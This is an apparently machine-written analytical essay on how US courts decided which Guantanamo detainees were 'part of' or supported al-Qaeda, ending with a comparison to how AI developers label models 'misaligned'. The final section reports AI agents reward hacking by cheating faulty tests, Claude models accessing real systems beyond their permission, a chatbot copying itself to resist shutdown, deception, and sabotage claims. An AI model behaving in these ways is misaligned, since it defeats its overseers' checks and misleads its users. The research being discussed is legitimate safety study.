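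*The Obama Administration's Overblown Internal Debate Over War on Terrorism Policy* (Ku, 2010) played down the division, and one of Ku's readers called it "tactical, rather than philosophical". But the disagreement mattered in Bensayah's case because the government had won in the trial court only on the ground of support. If Koh was right, the government needed another ground to detain him.

The administration left the argument between Koh and Johnson unsettled. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Bensayah v. Obama* (2010), the government's lawyers dropped the claim that Bensayah could be detained for supporting al-Qaeda and argued only that he was "part of" it. Their main accusation, that he arranged travel for al-Qaeda, stayed the same.

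Relabeling Bensayah as a member of al-Qaeda made his arrest in Bosnia less of a problem, because in a conventional war an enemy soldier remains a soldier even when he is far from the front. It is much harder to explain why an army may detain a civilian who helps the enemy from a country at peace.

The D.C. Circuit had endorsed detention for support in January 2010, but the government chose not to rely on that ground in *Bensayah* or, later that year, in *Salahi*. It did not renounce the power to detain supporters, and its general definition still covered people who "substantially supported" al-Qaeda. Ginsburg also left the question open by writing that the AUMF covers functional members "at the least".

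### What Congress added in section 1021

Congress addressed the question in section 1021 of the defence act for fiscal year 2012, which Obama signed at the end of 2011. The section affirms that the AUMF allows the armed forces to detain "covered persons", and four of its provisions matter here:

- Subsection (b)(1) covers anyone who planned, authorised, committed or aided the September 11 attacks, or harboured those responsible.
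- Subsection (b)(2) covers members of al-Qaeda, the Taliban or an associated force "engaged in hostilities" against America or its partners, and anyone who "substantially supported" one of these groups. It expressly includes people who committed a belligerent act, or who "directly supported such hostilities", on the enemy's side.
- Subsection (d) disclaims any intention to "limit or expand" the President's authority or the scope of the AUMF.
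- Subsection (e) leaves existing law unchanged for American citizens, lawful residents and anyone captured or arrested in the United States.

Subsection (b)(2) closely follows the definition the Justice Department proposed in March 2009, including the part that Bates rejected. Obama wrote in his signing statement (White House, 2011) that the section "solely codifies established authorities" and that subsection (d) confirmed this.

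In *Hedges v. Obama* (2013), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, Judge Lewis Kaplan offered an explanation for why Congress would add a phrase that does not appear in the AUMF and then deny changing anything. The AUMF authorises force against organisations but leaves open which individuals the government may detain. In his view, Congress settled a disputed point in subsection (b)(2), and added subsection (d) so that nobody could infer that earlier detentions had been unauthorised.

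This explanation makes sense of the text, but it does not prove that the AUMF always covered supporters. A declaration by Congress in 2011 is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant in 2001. Kaplan himself noted that many federal judges had read the AUMF differently, and that a law settling a reasonable dispute about an older one may affect people's rights. The history matters less for anyone detained after 2011, because the new statute expressly names supporters.

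### A challenge that ended without an answer

The *Hedges* case began soon after Obama signed the act. Christopher Hedges, a journalist, had interviewed al-Qaeda members and reported on 17 groups that the State Department listed as terrorist organisations. He and other writers and activists feared the government might treat such work as substantial support. Hedges testified that he did not understand what subsection (b)(2) covered and expected to change whom he associated with when he gave speeches.

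In 2012, the trial court ruled for them, holding that the AUMF did not authorise detention for support and that section 1021 was so vague and so threatening to free speech that it violated the First and Fifth Amendments. The court permanently barred the government from enforcing subsection (b)(2). The government quickly had the order suspended, and the Supreme Court refused to lift the suspension in February 2013, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hedges v. Obama*.

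A Lawfare commentary written before the appeal pointed out that the order would not stop the government from detaining anyone then in military custody. Judges in the Guantanamo cases had already defined membership so broadly that it covered most people the government might otherwise have held as supporters.

In July 2013 the Second Circuit threw out the trial court's order because none of the plaintiffs faced a sufficient threat of harm to have standing, the right to bring a case. The American plaintiffs lacked standing because section 1021 does not affect the government's power to detain citizens. The foreign plaintiffs had worked with WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, and the court assumed without deciding that subsection (b)(2) covered them. But they had not shown that the government had threatened to detain them or had detained anyone even remotely like them.

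The government had argued that the laws of war narrowed the meaning of "substantially supported", and that the foreign plaintiffs were civilians whom those laws did not allow it to detain. Kaplan declined to adopt the government's self-imposed limits as law, so journalists had an assurance from government lawyers but no ruling they could rely on later.

### Al-Hela and support without membership

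A D.C. Circuit panel gave a much clearer answer in 2020, in the case of Abdulsalam al-Hela, a Yemeni tribal sheikh. His businesses included pharmaceuticals, used cars, weapons and oil exploration. He also helped one of Yemen's security services deport foreign Arabs who had settled there after fighting the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

The trial judge, Royce Lamberth, found that al-Hela had gone beyond the deportation programme by moving fighters within Yemen and across borders and using his government contacts to get them false papers. Al-Hela disappeared on a business trip to Cairo in September 2002 and arrived at Guantanamo two years later. The government's case against him resembled its case against Bensayah, but this time it kept its argument about support, and the appeals court upheld the judge's findings against the detainee.

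In the D.C. Circuit's *Al Hela v. Trump* (2020), Judge Neomi Rao held that substantial support is enough by itself to justify detention. Al-Hela had argued that a supporter must be "effectively a part of" the enemy's forces. Rao replied that Congress had written "part of *or* substantially supported", so either is enough. This is the best argument in the opinion, because al-Hela's reading would make the words after "or" almost redundant.

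He also argued that the support had to be direct and connected to hostilities, because subsection (b)(2) mentions people who "directly supported such hostilities". Rao answered that the word "including" introduces those people as examples, not as the whole category. She read the phrase "engaged in hostilities" as describing the enemy forces, not the person who helps them. Both readings follow the statute's grammar.

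Rao's use of the military commission statutes is less convincing. They refer to someone who "purposefully and materially supported hostilities", and she quoted a dictionary to show that "materially" and "substantially" mean much the same. But her comparison leaves out "purposefully", which does not appear in section 1021. The statutes also concern support for hostilities, while section 1021 concerns support for an organisation, which is broader because someone might pay for a group's schools or its members' medical care.

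Al-Hela argued that his support was too old and too sporadic. Rao held that help given before September 11 can count even if it had nothing to do with the attacks, and that the effect of a later gap in support depends on the facts. She agreed with Lamberth that the roughly sixteen months between al-Hela's last support and his disappearance did not help him, partly because he had done nothing to suggest he had abandoned the relationship. She contrasted him with a detainee in an earlier case, whom al-Qaeda had tortured as a suspected spy.

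This is hard on a supporter who stops helping, because he never joined the group and so has no membership to end. A member can leave, although he may struggle to prove that he did. The presumption that a freed prisoner will rejoin the fight is also weaker for a supporter, because past help shows less about what an outsider will do next.

### What survived the full court's review

The D.C. Circuit vacated the panel's judgment in April 2021 so that all its active judges could rehear al-Hela's due process claims. Two years later the full court reinstated the judgment on everything else, including the ruling on support, and left in place the finding that al-Hela had substantially supported al-Qaeda and its associated forces. It did not reinstate the panel's broader ruling that the Due Process Clause does not protect Guantanamo prisoners, because the majority chose not to decide that question.

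The court sent the case back to Lamberth's court on one issue, whether a government review board's June 2021 finding undermined the power to detain al-Hela under the AUMF. The board had found that holding him was no longer necessary to protect the United States from a significant threat. Judge Robert Wilkins, writing for the majority, expressed no view on the answer. In *Awad* the court had treated a detainee's dangerousness as irrelevant, so the remand gave a limited new argument to prisoners whom the government considers safe to transfer.

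In *Al-Bihani*, Brown had denied that the laws of war limit the President's powers under the AUMF. Wilkins also called her paragraph on this "nonbinding dictum" and the matter "an open question in our circuit". That ended the argument over whether the seven judges' statement in 2010 had made her paragraph nonbinding.

It could also revive Bates's objection. If the laws of war limit the AUMF, a supporter could argue that they do not permit his detention. He would still have to overcome section 1021, which expressly covers supporters. But that section also refers to detention "under the law of war", so he could argue that Congress did not mean to authorize more than those laws allow.

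### A man who only arranges travel

Suppose a man in Vienna spends two years buying plane tickets for al-Qaeda recruits. He knows who they are and wants them to reach the fighting. Al-Qaeda members send him names, but he is free to refuse. He has never trained, sworn an oath or helped plan an attack, and he has no ties to the United States.

| Authority | Can the government detain him? | Why |
|---|---|---|
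| *Hamlily* (2009) | Uncertain | Support is not a ground, but frequent help may show that he is part of al-Qaeda |
| *Al-Bihani* (2010) | Probably | Purposeful and material support is enough |
| Koh's reported position | Probably not | He is a supporter far from the battlefield |
| *Bensayah* (2010) | Probably, as a member | He coordinates his work with al-Qaeda |
| Section 1021 (2011) | Yes, if his help is substantial | The statute does not require membership |
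| *Hedges* (2013) | No answer | The court decided only that the plaintiffs could not sue |
| *Al Hela* (2020) | Very probably | Arranging logistics can be substantial support |

Now suppose that nobody sends him names, and he finds would-be recruits online, chooses whom to help and never contacts al-Qaeda. Under *Bensayah* he looks like a freelancer, and under *Hamlily* he would have a strong case for release. But section 1021 contains no exception for freelancers, and Rao did not require a supporter to coordinate with the group. The detainee could still argue that he had supported only the travellers, not al-Qaeda itself, but that argument would be weaker if many of them had joined the group.

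The place of arrest could matter more than his independence. If police arrested him while he was changing planes in Chicago, section 1021 would not settle whether the military could hold him, because subsection (e) leaves the existing law on such arrests unchanged. The government would have to rely on the AUMF itself, which does not mention support.

*Al Hela* also does not quite establish that arranging travel is enough by itself. Rao relied on al-Hela's travel work together with his long-standing ties to jihadists and his indirect support for actual or attempted attacks. Only the travel work has a parallel in the case against the man in Vienna. Rao did not say how many journeys a person must arrange before his help becomes substantial. She treated that as a question of law, so the D.C. Circuit would decide it afresh on appeal.

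## Is the test too loose to limit anyone?

A Bush administration lawyer told Judge Joyce Green of the federal trial court in Washington that the President could detain a "little old lady in Switzerland" who wrote checks to what she thought was a charity for Afghan orphans but was really a front for al-Qaeda (Mortlock 2010, *Definite Detention*). The "part of" test would protect her, because she does nothing in concert with al-Qaeda and does not know she is dealing with it.

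So the test does exclude some people. Its critics worry more about men who had much closer ties to the group, such as a volunteer who slept at a guesthouse and left Afghanistan with fighters. They doubt that anyone could tell such a man in advance what he would have to show to win his case.

### No list and no weights

Judges widely agree that the government may detain members of al-Qaeda but agree much less on what makes someone a member, according to *Who May Be Held?* (Chesney 2011). Robert Chesney, a law professor and co-author of the Brookings studies, explains that Congress normally doesn't specify which individuals count as the enemy when it authorises a war. He says this did no harm in most earlier wars because enemy soldiers wanted their captors to recognise them. Recognition entitled them to treatment as prisoners of war and protected them from prosecution for ordinary acts of combat,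 whereas a member of al-Qaeda gains nothing by admitting membership.

Defenders of the test reply, as Ginsburg did in *Bensayah*, that al-Qaeda's secrecy makes a complete list of criteria for membership impossible. But partial lists already existed. In the al-Marri case, Judge Wilkinson had named three signs of membership that a court can look for without knowing the group's full structure: statements identifying oneself with the group, a part in its hierarchy, and knowing, overt steps to help its activities.

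Secrecy is an even weaker excuse for not saying how much each kind of evidence counts. A judge can decide whether a month at a training camp counts for more than a week at a guesthouse without knowing how al-Qaeda's committees work. The D.C. Circuit has instead called a stay at either place "overwhelming" evidence.

Some former federal judges thought that deciding case by case had worked well, and in Human Rights First's *Habeas Works* they praised the trial court for developing a "consistent, coherent, and stable jurisprudence". This praise was too generous, because the trial judges disagreed about whether support was a ground for detention and about what their own command-structure test required.

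Chesney would prefer legislation because these opinions affect more than detention at Guantanamo. Government lawyers read them when they advise commanders, and the statute that allows detention also allows killing. A prisoner whom the government mistakes for a member can petition a judge, but courts do not ordinarily review a decision to attack someone, so a vague definition of membership could do more damage in those decisions. Congress did legislate at the end of 2011, but it repeated the words "part of" without defining them.

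### The company a man keeps

In January 2005, Judge Green ruled that the government would violate due process if it held a man "solely because of his contacts" with people or organisations tied to terrorism. She wanted detention to depend on terrorist activity that he had carried out or helped with himself. The judges in the later Guantanamo cases mostly disagreed and, as Chesney records, treated membership alone as enough for detention.

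The phrase "guilt by association" combines two complaints about the standard. The first is that a man who has harmed nobody can lose his liberty because he belongs to a group. The usual defence is that armies have always held enemy soldiers for membership alone, and for this complaint the comparison is fair. The second complaint is that judges decide whether he belongs by looking at his companions and his route. The defence doesn't address this, because nobody has to work out from a soldier's friends whether he enlisted.

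Denbeaux, Hafetz and colleagues (2012), in *No Hearing Habeas*, give some idea of how much depended on such evidence. The team, from Seton Hall University's law school, reviewed the published trial-court opinions on 46 detainees and recorded what the government alleged and whether the judge accepted it. (Mark Denbeaux also represented Guantanamo prisoners.) The government alleged a suspicious travel route in 36 of the 46 cases, more often than any of the other three allegations they examined. It alleged a hostile act in only 23.

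Judges accepted that ten men had committed a hostile act, and all ten lost. But 15 of the 25 men who lost did so without such a finding. In three of those cases the judge rejected the allegation of a hostile act, in three the judge did not say whether it was true, and in nine there was no such allegation. These outcomes are not errors under a membership test, but they show how much depends on the evidence of membership.

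Chesney thinks judges have overlooked a body of law that openly allows detention on looser grounds. The Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in wars between states, allows a state to intern some of them for security reasons. The treaty does not list criteria, but the Red Cross's commentary mentions membership of a dangerous organisation as one possible basis. The United States interned tens of thousands of people in Iraq on security grounds.

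The test is hard to defend by comparing it to internment, because internment depends on the threat a person poses and *Awad* made danger irrelevant. The government gets the most convenient part of each regime. It may hold a detainee without showing that he is dangerous, as if he were a soldier, and it may prove his connection to the enemy with evidence that no army would need for its prisoners.

### Leaving the group from a cell

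The government has to show that a man was part of the enemy when it captured him. Nothing he does afterwards affects that question, not even sincerely renouncing al-Qaeda. The statute allows the government to hold him until hostilities end, which can take many years. In 2020, 18 years after Abdul Razak Ali's capture, the D.C. Circuit was still citing that end point in the second case he brought.

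As supporters of this rule point out, wartime detention exists to stop captured fighters from going back to the war, but holding someone who would never go back does not serve that purpose. The better argument for the rule is that presuming every prisoner would fight again spares an army thousands of separate inquiries. But the military has been making those inquiries at Guantanamo since 2004, so the presumption saves it very little work there.

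Mortlock proposes that detention should end when membership does. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith had already argued in 2005 that the end of the war should be judged separately for each prisoner, and that hostilities with a particular man are over once he poses no substantial danger of rejoining them. Mortlock thinks this leaves "danger" too open, and that courts should ask whether the man is a member at the end of detention, as they do at the beginning.

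He relies partly on the case of Abdulrahim Janko, a Syrian who won before Judge Leon in 2009. Janko had spent several days at a guesthouse used by al-Qaeda and Taliban fighters, where he helped clean some weapons, and then 18 days at an al-Qaeda camp. Al-Qaeda later tortured him into confessing that he was an American spy, and he spent about 18 months in a prison in Kandahar. American forces found a videotape of his torture and mistook him for a trainee suicide bomber.

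Leon asked what the relationship had originally been, what had happened since, and how much time had passed before Janko's capture. All three answers favoured him. The government conceded that someone could stop being an enemy combatant but denied that Janko had.

Mortlock would apply Leon's approach to changes that happen in custody. He compares wartime detention with quarantine and the commitment of dangerous mentally ill people, where the state may hold someone for public safety but must release him once the reason for holding him ends. He also notes that even the Third Geneva Convention, in Article 110, requires captors to send home incurably wounded and sick prisoners before the war ends. The government never treated Awad as a prisoner of war, but he lost a leg before his capture, which makes him seem comparable to the prisoners Article 110 covers.

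Mortlock's proposal has a problem that he could not have fully dealt with in 2010. He defines a member as someone in a command hierarchy who is "ready and able to accept orders from a superior", but that summer the D.C. Circuit stopped requiring a place in such a hierarchy. It is hard to see how courts could apply the functional approach to a prisoner, who performs no function for al-Qaeda. They would have to free everyone if they asked what each prisoner was doing for the group now, and would free no one if they asked only what he used to do.

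Mortlock's answer would have to depend on whether a man has sincerely given up his loyalty, and a man can easily fake that. He describes the risk himself. The government claimed that Abdallah al-Ajmi, a Kuwaiti, had joined the Taliban but seen little combat, and it sent him home in 2005. In March 2008 al-Ajmi drove a truck bomb onto an Iraqi army base and killed 13 soldiers. Mortlock thinks careful individual review can reduce this danger to an acceptable level. Perhaps it can, but al-Ajmi would have looked like a marginal case on paper.

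Some critics blame *Awad* for making it too hard for detainees to show that they had left al-Qaeda. In *A Reply for Ben*, the law professor Stephen Vladeck (2012) lists it among the rulings he finds largely inconsistent with the Supreme Court's, and recalls it as making a break with the group "virtually impossible to prove". He was writing in a hurry and said he was relying on memory. *Awad* held that a detainee's dangerousness does not matter, but it did not decide how he could show that he had left. *Salahi* later kept the burden of proof on the government, even for someone who had sworn an oath to al-Qaeda.

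### The board that asks about danger

The executive branch does assess whether a prisoner is still dangerous, and has used review boards to do so since 2004. The earlier boards, each made up of three military officers, could also recommend holding a man for his intelligence value, which is hard to reconcile with the *Hamdi* plurality's statement that the AUMF does not authorise indefinite detention for interrogation. The Periodic Review Board, set up under President Obama, asks whether detention is still necessary to protect the United States from a continuing significant threat.

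On May 15, 2014, the board decided by consensus that holding Al-Bihani was no longer necessary, according to the International Crimes Database. This did not contradict the court rulings against him.

| | Habeas court | Periodic Review Board |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Was he part of, or did he substantially support, an enemy force? | Does the United States still need to hold him because of a significant threat? |
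| Period that matters most | Up to his capture | The present |
| Answer for Al-Bihani | Yes (2009 and 2010) | No (2014) |
| Result if he succeeds | The judge can order his release | The government may transfer him once it finds a country to take him |

The board makes the detention system as a whole less rigid than the court's test, but it does not narrow the test. Its approval is also weaker than a court order, because the prisoner cannot use it to demand a release date. The Defense Department did not send Al-Bihani to Oman until January 2017, more than two and a half years after the board cleared him. It had sent Awad there a year earlier, and Bensayah had been in Algeria since 2013. None of the three left because a judge ordered it. By January 2025 the prison held 15 men.

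### Why detainees stopped winning

Denbeaux and colleagues found that detainees won 20 of 34 cases (59 percent) in the trial court before July 13, 2010. After that date they won one of 12, and the D.C. Circuit later vacated that win. The count sensibly leaves out the 17 Uighurs, whose cases distort the usual tally. In 2012 Brookings reported that the press counted 38 wins for detainees and 21 losses. Without the Uighurs, there were 21 of each.

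The dividing date is that of *Al-Adahi v. Obama*, the first case in which the D.C. Circuit reversed a detainee's win. The court had rejected the command-structure test in *Awad* and *Bensayah* only a few weeks earlier, so the looser definition of membership may seem to explain the collapse.

The count cannot show which of the three decisions, *Awad*, *Bensayah* or *Al-Adahi*, mattered. Only one trial ruling, which the detainee won, fell between *Bensayah* on June 28 and *Al-Adahi*. Dividing the count at *Awad* on June 2 gives almost the same result, with detainees winning 19 of 33 cases before it and two of 13 after.

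The dates that Denbeaux and colleagues list for each ruling allow one more comparison, with the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Al-Bihani*.

| Date of trial-court ruling | Cases | Detainee wins |
|---|---|---|
| Before *Al-Bihani* (November 2008 to December 2009) | 24 | 15 |
| Between *Al-Bihani* and *Al-Adahi* (January to July 2010) | 10 | 5 |
| After *Al-Adahi* (July 2010 to October 2011) | 12 | 1 |

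*Al-Bihani* endorsed a broad detention power and suggested in a footnote that a guesthouse visit might be enough to justify detention. Detainees still won half their cases in the months after the ruling, and their win rate did not fall sharply until later. This is weak evidence, because the middle row covers only ten cases.

*Al-Adahi* was mainly about evidence. The appeals court criticised the trial judge for testing the government's facts one at a time, and called for "conditional probability analysis", which means judging each fact in the light of the others. This is sound in principle. If one innocent traveller in five took a certain route, one in five stayed at a certain guesthouse, and the two facts are unrelated, then only one in 25 did both. The two facts together are therefore much stronger evidence than either alone.

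But the same reasoning can help a detainee. If everyone who took the road slept at the guesthouse, then one innocent traveller in five did both, and the second fact adds no evidence beyond the first. Many of the facts in these cases are linked in this way, because a man who accepted a recruiter's help would tend to get the route, the house and the companions together.

The Seton Hall figures are consistent with a change in how judges treated evidence. Across the four kinds of allegation, judges rejected 34 of 85 (40 percent) before *Al-Adahi* and four of 29 (14 percent) afterwards. A looser definition of "part of" cannot by itself explain why judges began to believe more of the government's facts, because a fact such as whether a man slept at a particular house does not depend on that definition. Better evidence in the later cases could also explain the lower rejection rate.

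The definition could still have mattered once a judge had accepted the facts. Before *Al-Adahi*, judges accepted a guesthouse allegation in ten cases, and three of those detainees still won. Afterwards, judges accepted such an allegation in five cases, and all five detainees lost. If each had still had a three-in-ten chance of winning, all five would lose about one time in six, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

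The percentages also don't show how the cases differed. Five of the 20 early wins look more like one, because they came on a single day in November 2008, when Judge Leon refused to rely on one document against five men arrested in Bosnia.

*Latif v. Obama*, a later ruling on evidence that critics often mention alongside *Al-Adahi*, played no part in the fall, because the D.C. Circuit decided it two days after the last trial ruling in the Seton Hall count. The court told judges to presume that government intelligence reports are accurate records. Jonathan Hafetz, who worked on the count, raised a serious objection on Balkinization (2011). He argued that courts normally reserve such a presumption for the findings of other courts, which are made in public with lawyers on both sides. An interrogator's notes on a prisoner without a lawyer lack those safeguards.

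The record on appeal was even more one-sided. By May 2012 the D.C. Circuit had reviewed six detainee wins and upheld none. Benjamin Wittes of Brookings suggested that the government had appealed only where it expected to win. A detainees' lawyer replied on Lawfare that the government had been losing most of its cases in the trial court, so its appeals should have been the harder ones to win. Two detainees who had lost in March 2010 asked the court to dismiss their appeals. Emptywheel's *The Quiet Death of Habeas Corpus* says they had given up the appeals as lost.

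### Whether the appeals court is at fault

Denbeaux and colleagues conclude that the D.C. Circuit made the review promised in *Boumediene* "essentially meaningless". Other scholars agree. Payne (2013) quotes Hafetz as writing that the court had in effect taken away judges' power to order a release.

Wittes (2012), in *Comments on the New Seton Hall Report*, accepts that the court set out to change how trial judges decided these cases and succeeded. But appeals courts are supposed to correct trial courts, and a lower win rate does not show that the correction was wrong. Most of the remaining prisoners may really have been part of enemy forces. He is right that a win rate means little unless we know how many detainees should win, and nobody does. By the same reasoning, the early wins did not prove that the detentions had been lawless. Wittes writes in *More on the Scorecard* that they showed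 the government often could not meet standards that courts settled on afterwards.

Vladeck takes a position between the two. In *Me on the D.C. Circuit's Post-Boumediene Jurisprudence* (2011), he finds the charge of disloyalty to the Supreme Court fair for a small group of rulings. He thinks reasonable people can dispute the results of most of the others without accusing the judges of ignoring precedent. The next year he attributed the real resistance to four judges, Brown, Kavanaugh, Randolph and Silberman. In *My Last Word (for Now) on the D.C. Circuit and Boumediene* (2012), he adds that the Supreme Court had left the lower courts a good deal of leeway.

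This is a better defense of the court than of the test. *Awad* and *Bensayah* were unanimous, and of the six judges who decided them, only Silberman is on Vladeck's list. The functional approach therefore came from the court's mainstream, whatever one thinks of the rulings on evidence.

In *Ali*, Judge Edwards asked whether habeas had become "functionally useless". Vladeck (2013), in *Judge Edwards and "Functionally Useless" Habeas*, replied that Edwards would have a stronger argument if he blamed the procedural rules, especially the court's approach to probability, for making the detention standard too easy to meet. Vladeck thought it was too late to complain that judges had invented the standard, because Congress had written it into the 2011 statute.

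The Seton Hall figures give him some support, since the clearest change they show is in which facts judges believed. But the standard and the rules of proof are harder to separate than he allows. If membership required a specific act, such as taking an order or doing a job for the group, suspicious circumstances would have to point to that act. Because "sufficiently involved" has no fixed content, almost any contact with al-Qaeda is relevant to it, so a court that combines weak facts can count many more of them.

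## Is "misaligned" a similarly loose label when applied to an AI system?

Judges infer that a man was "part of" al-Qaeda from what he did, without a list of which acts are enough. AI developers do something similar when they call a system "misaligned", which roughly means that its behaviour or aims depart from what its developers or users intend. Neither the judges in the Guantanamo cases nor the AI researchers cited here make this comparison. It works fairly well for how people apply the two labels, but less well for what the labels describe.

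### What developers count as misaligned

In an April 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covered actions "contrary to Claude's constitution" and others that it expected to be "self-evidently undesirable", whether or not the model intended harm. The constitution sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, so evaluators can check an action against its text. "Self-evidently undesirable" gives them very little to check against, and is nearly as circular as the D.C. Circuit's "sufficiently involved".

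The label covers very different kinds of behaviour. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it counted both deception and "cooperation with misuse of the model by a user" as misaligned. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and coached whistleblowers, and calls all of these alignment failures. Assisting fraud may reflect too much obedience, and coaching a whistleblower too little.

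OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the word more broadly still. The company explains on its alignment blog that it trains models to benefit users and looks for signs in users' reactions that a model has failed to do so. It treats such failures as misaligned behaviour even when the users have not noticed anything wrong. This usage makes it hard to distinguish a misaligned answer from a merely bad one.

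Developers and users can also want different things. In November 2026 some users claimed that Claude was silently sabotaging their machine-learning projects. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) points out that Anthropic had openly limited the abilities of its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, in some areas of AI research. The company had weakened such help in the earlier Fable 5 without showing the user, but dropped that policy after criticism. A model that limits its help in this way follows its developer's intentions and frustrates its user's, so it is both aligned and misaligned under the usual definition.

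Anthropic also applies the label to different things, including single acts, such as a lie, and whole models. In September 2026, for example, it called Claude Mythos 5.1 a "slight regression on overall misaligned behavior". Testers also score individual runs, each covering one task or conversation, and report how many went wrong. Anthropic has also written about removing training environments that "incentivize misaligned behaviors", which attributes the behavior partly to training.

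Inferring that a model is misaligned from a bad act is much like inferring a man's membership from his conduct. Anthropic does not always make that inference. In one assessment, it reported that a model had been willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but concluded that this did not imply a "significantly elevated risk" of seriously harmful ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment, which would appear across most situations, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in some. The D.C. Circuit has no comparable categories and decides only whether a man is part of al-Qaeda.

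### Behaviour and aims

Testers have to infer whether an AI system's aims are misaligned from what it does, and the same act often fits several aims. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. If Claude took the systems for practice targets, it was doing the assigned exercise, but if it carried on despite good evidence that they were real, its behaviour was much worse.

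Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, a willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow task, and "motivated reasoning". Anyone reading the records can see the harmful actions, but "motivated reasoning" is a claim about how the model reached its decisions and needs more evidence. The same difficulty arose with Awad, whose presence on the hospital floor was consistent with his being either a fighter or a trapped patient.

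Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers state which of three things they have shown:

- Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate in a certain set-up.
- Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has an effect that matters for safety, whatever its cause.
- Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, by changing one factor at a time and ruling out other explanations.

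On one view, any claim about a model's intentions is unsupported without causal evidence. Most of the Guantanamo rulings would not meet that standard, since the judges infer a man's purpose from his behaviour and cannot run experiments.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave finished language models extra training on code with security holes. The models then became broadly misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts. Betley's team called this "emergent misalignment". It did not appear when the training examples contained the same code but explained that the user wanted it for a computer security class, so the apparent purpose of writing the code mattered.

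Later researchers produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, and even a very small addition to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) could cause it. The affected models could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so they had not simply lost their safety training.

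The best reason to think that "misaligned" can describe more than a list of bad acts is that one narrow change can alter a model's answers on many unrelated subjects, so those answers probably have a common source. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect was uneven across questions. They also found that the model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how its answers would score afterwards, which suggests that some of the pattern was there from the start.

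The reported rates are less certain than the effect itself. Researchers usually have another language model grade the answers. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored the same answers with different graders and cut-off rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

They also trained a small Llama model on two harmless but odd datasets, one about unpopular aesthetic tastes and one about toilet humour and the like. Afterwards, 5.88 and 4.52 percent of its coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned. A rate of 6 percent after training on harmful text is therefore little evidence that the harm in the text caused the misalignment, because almost any strange text might have produced a similar rate.

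### The chimpanzee comparison

The best-known critique of this kind of evidence concerns "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers thought they were close to a breakthrough. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

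Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that research on AI scheming relies too much on anecdotes and often lacks hypotheses and control conditions. They also argue that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming and describe their results as if AI systems had beliefs and intentions.

A researcher suggested using the website TaskRabbit and did the browsing for GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in the widely repeated anecdote that it hired a worker there and lied to him about being blind. In a study of chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which may just be bad moves.

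Summerfield and colleagues' argument about theory is the most relevant to the "part of" test. Many experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish some maths problems and to let itself be shut down. When the model sometimes follows the wrong one, researchers report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model told to recommend one dessert but informed that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two, though the experiment has the same structure.

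In a similar example from Quanta Magazine (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server and "really doesn't want to be shut down". The transcripts showed that a human had told the chatbot to care about its goal.

These criticisms weaken claims about how often models scheme, or whether they tend to do so unprompted. They matter less for claims about what a model can do. One sufficiently elaborate deception shows that a model is capable of it, and one clear violation refutes a developer's claim that a model always follows its rules.

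Their complaint about mental language is also less convincing. They compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a villain reveals nothing about his own beliefs. But people who use these models deal almost entirely with one role, the helpful assistant, so what that character seems to want matters a good deal even if there are no real desires behind it.

Another objection is that the stakes are too high to wait for good evidence. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of an outcome should not change how anyone reads the data. Gupta and colleagues answer more usefully that weak evidence can justify scrutinising a model more closely, but not calling the matter settled. *Scheming in the wild*, a 2026 study of real incidents, accepts that many experiments are unrealistic and lack hypotheses, but concludes that they still point to "genuinely concerning" behaviour.

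The critique is also dated. In 2025 much of the evidence came from invented scenarios, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and accessing data that required a token or a fee. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and called the actions "unintended", a cautious word that leaves the model's aims open.

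### An agent and its teammates

Much of the evidence against the Guantanamo prisoners concerned the people they associated with. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how association affects AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools and little human direction. Reward hacking is cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80 percent of which were sessions of a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

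Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so every correct solution failed. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code just to satisfy the test and had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

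A tester who watched only the lone agents would probably call the model honest, and one who watched only the teams with an accepted cheat would call it dishonest, though the model's weights were the same in both cases. Asking whether the model is dishonest is therefore misleading without saying where it is working.

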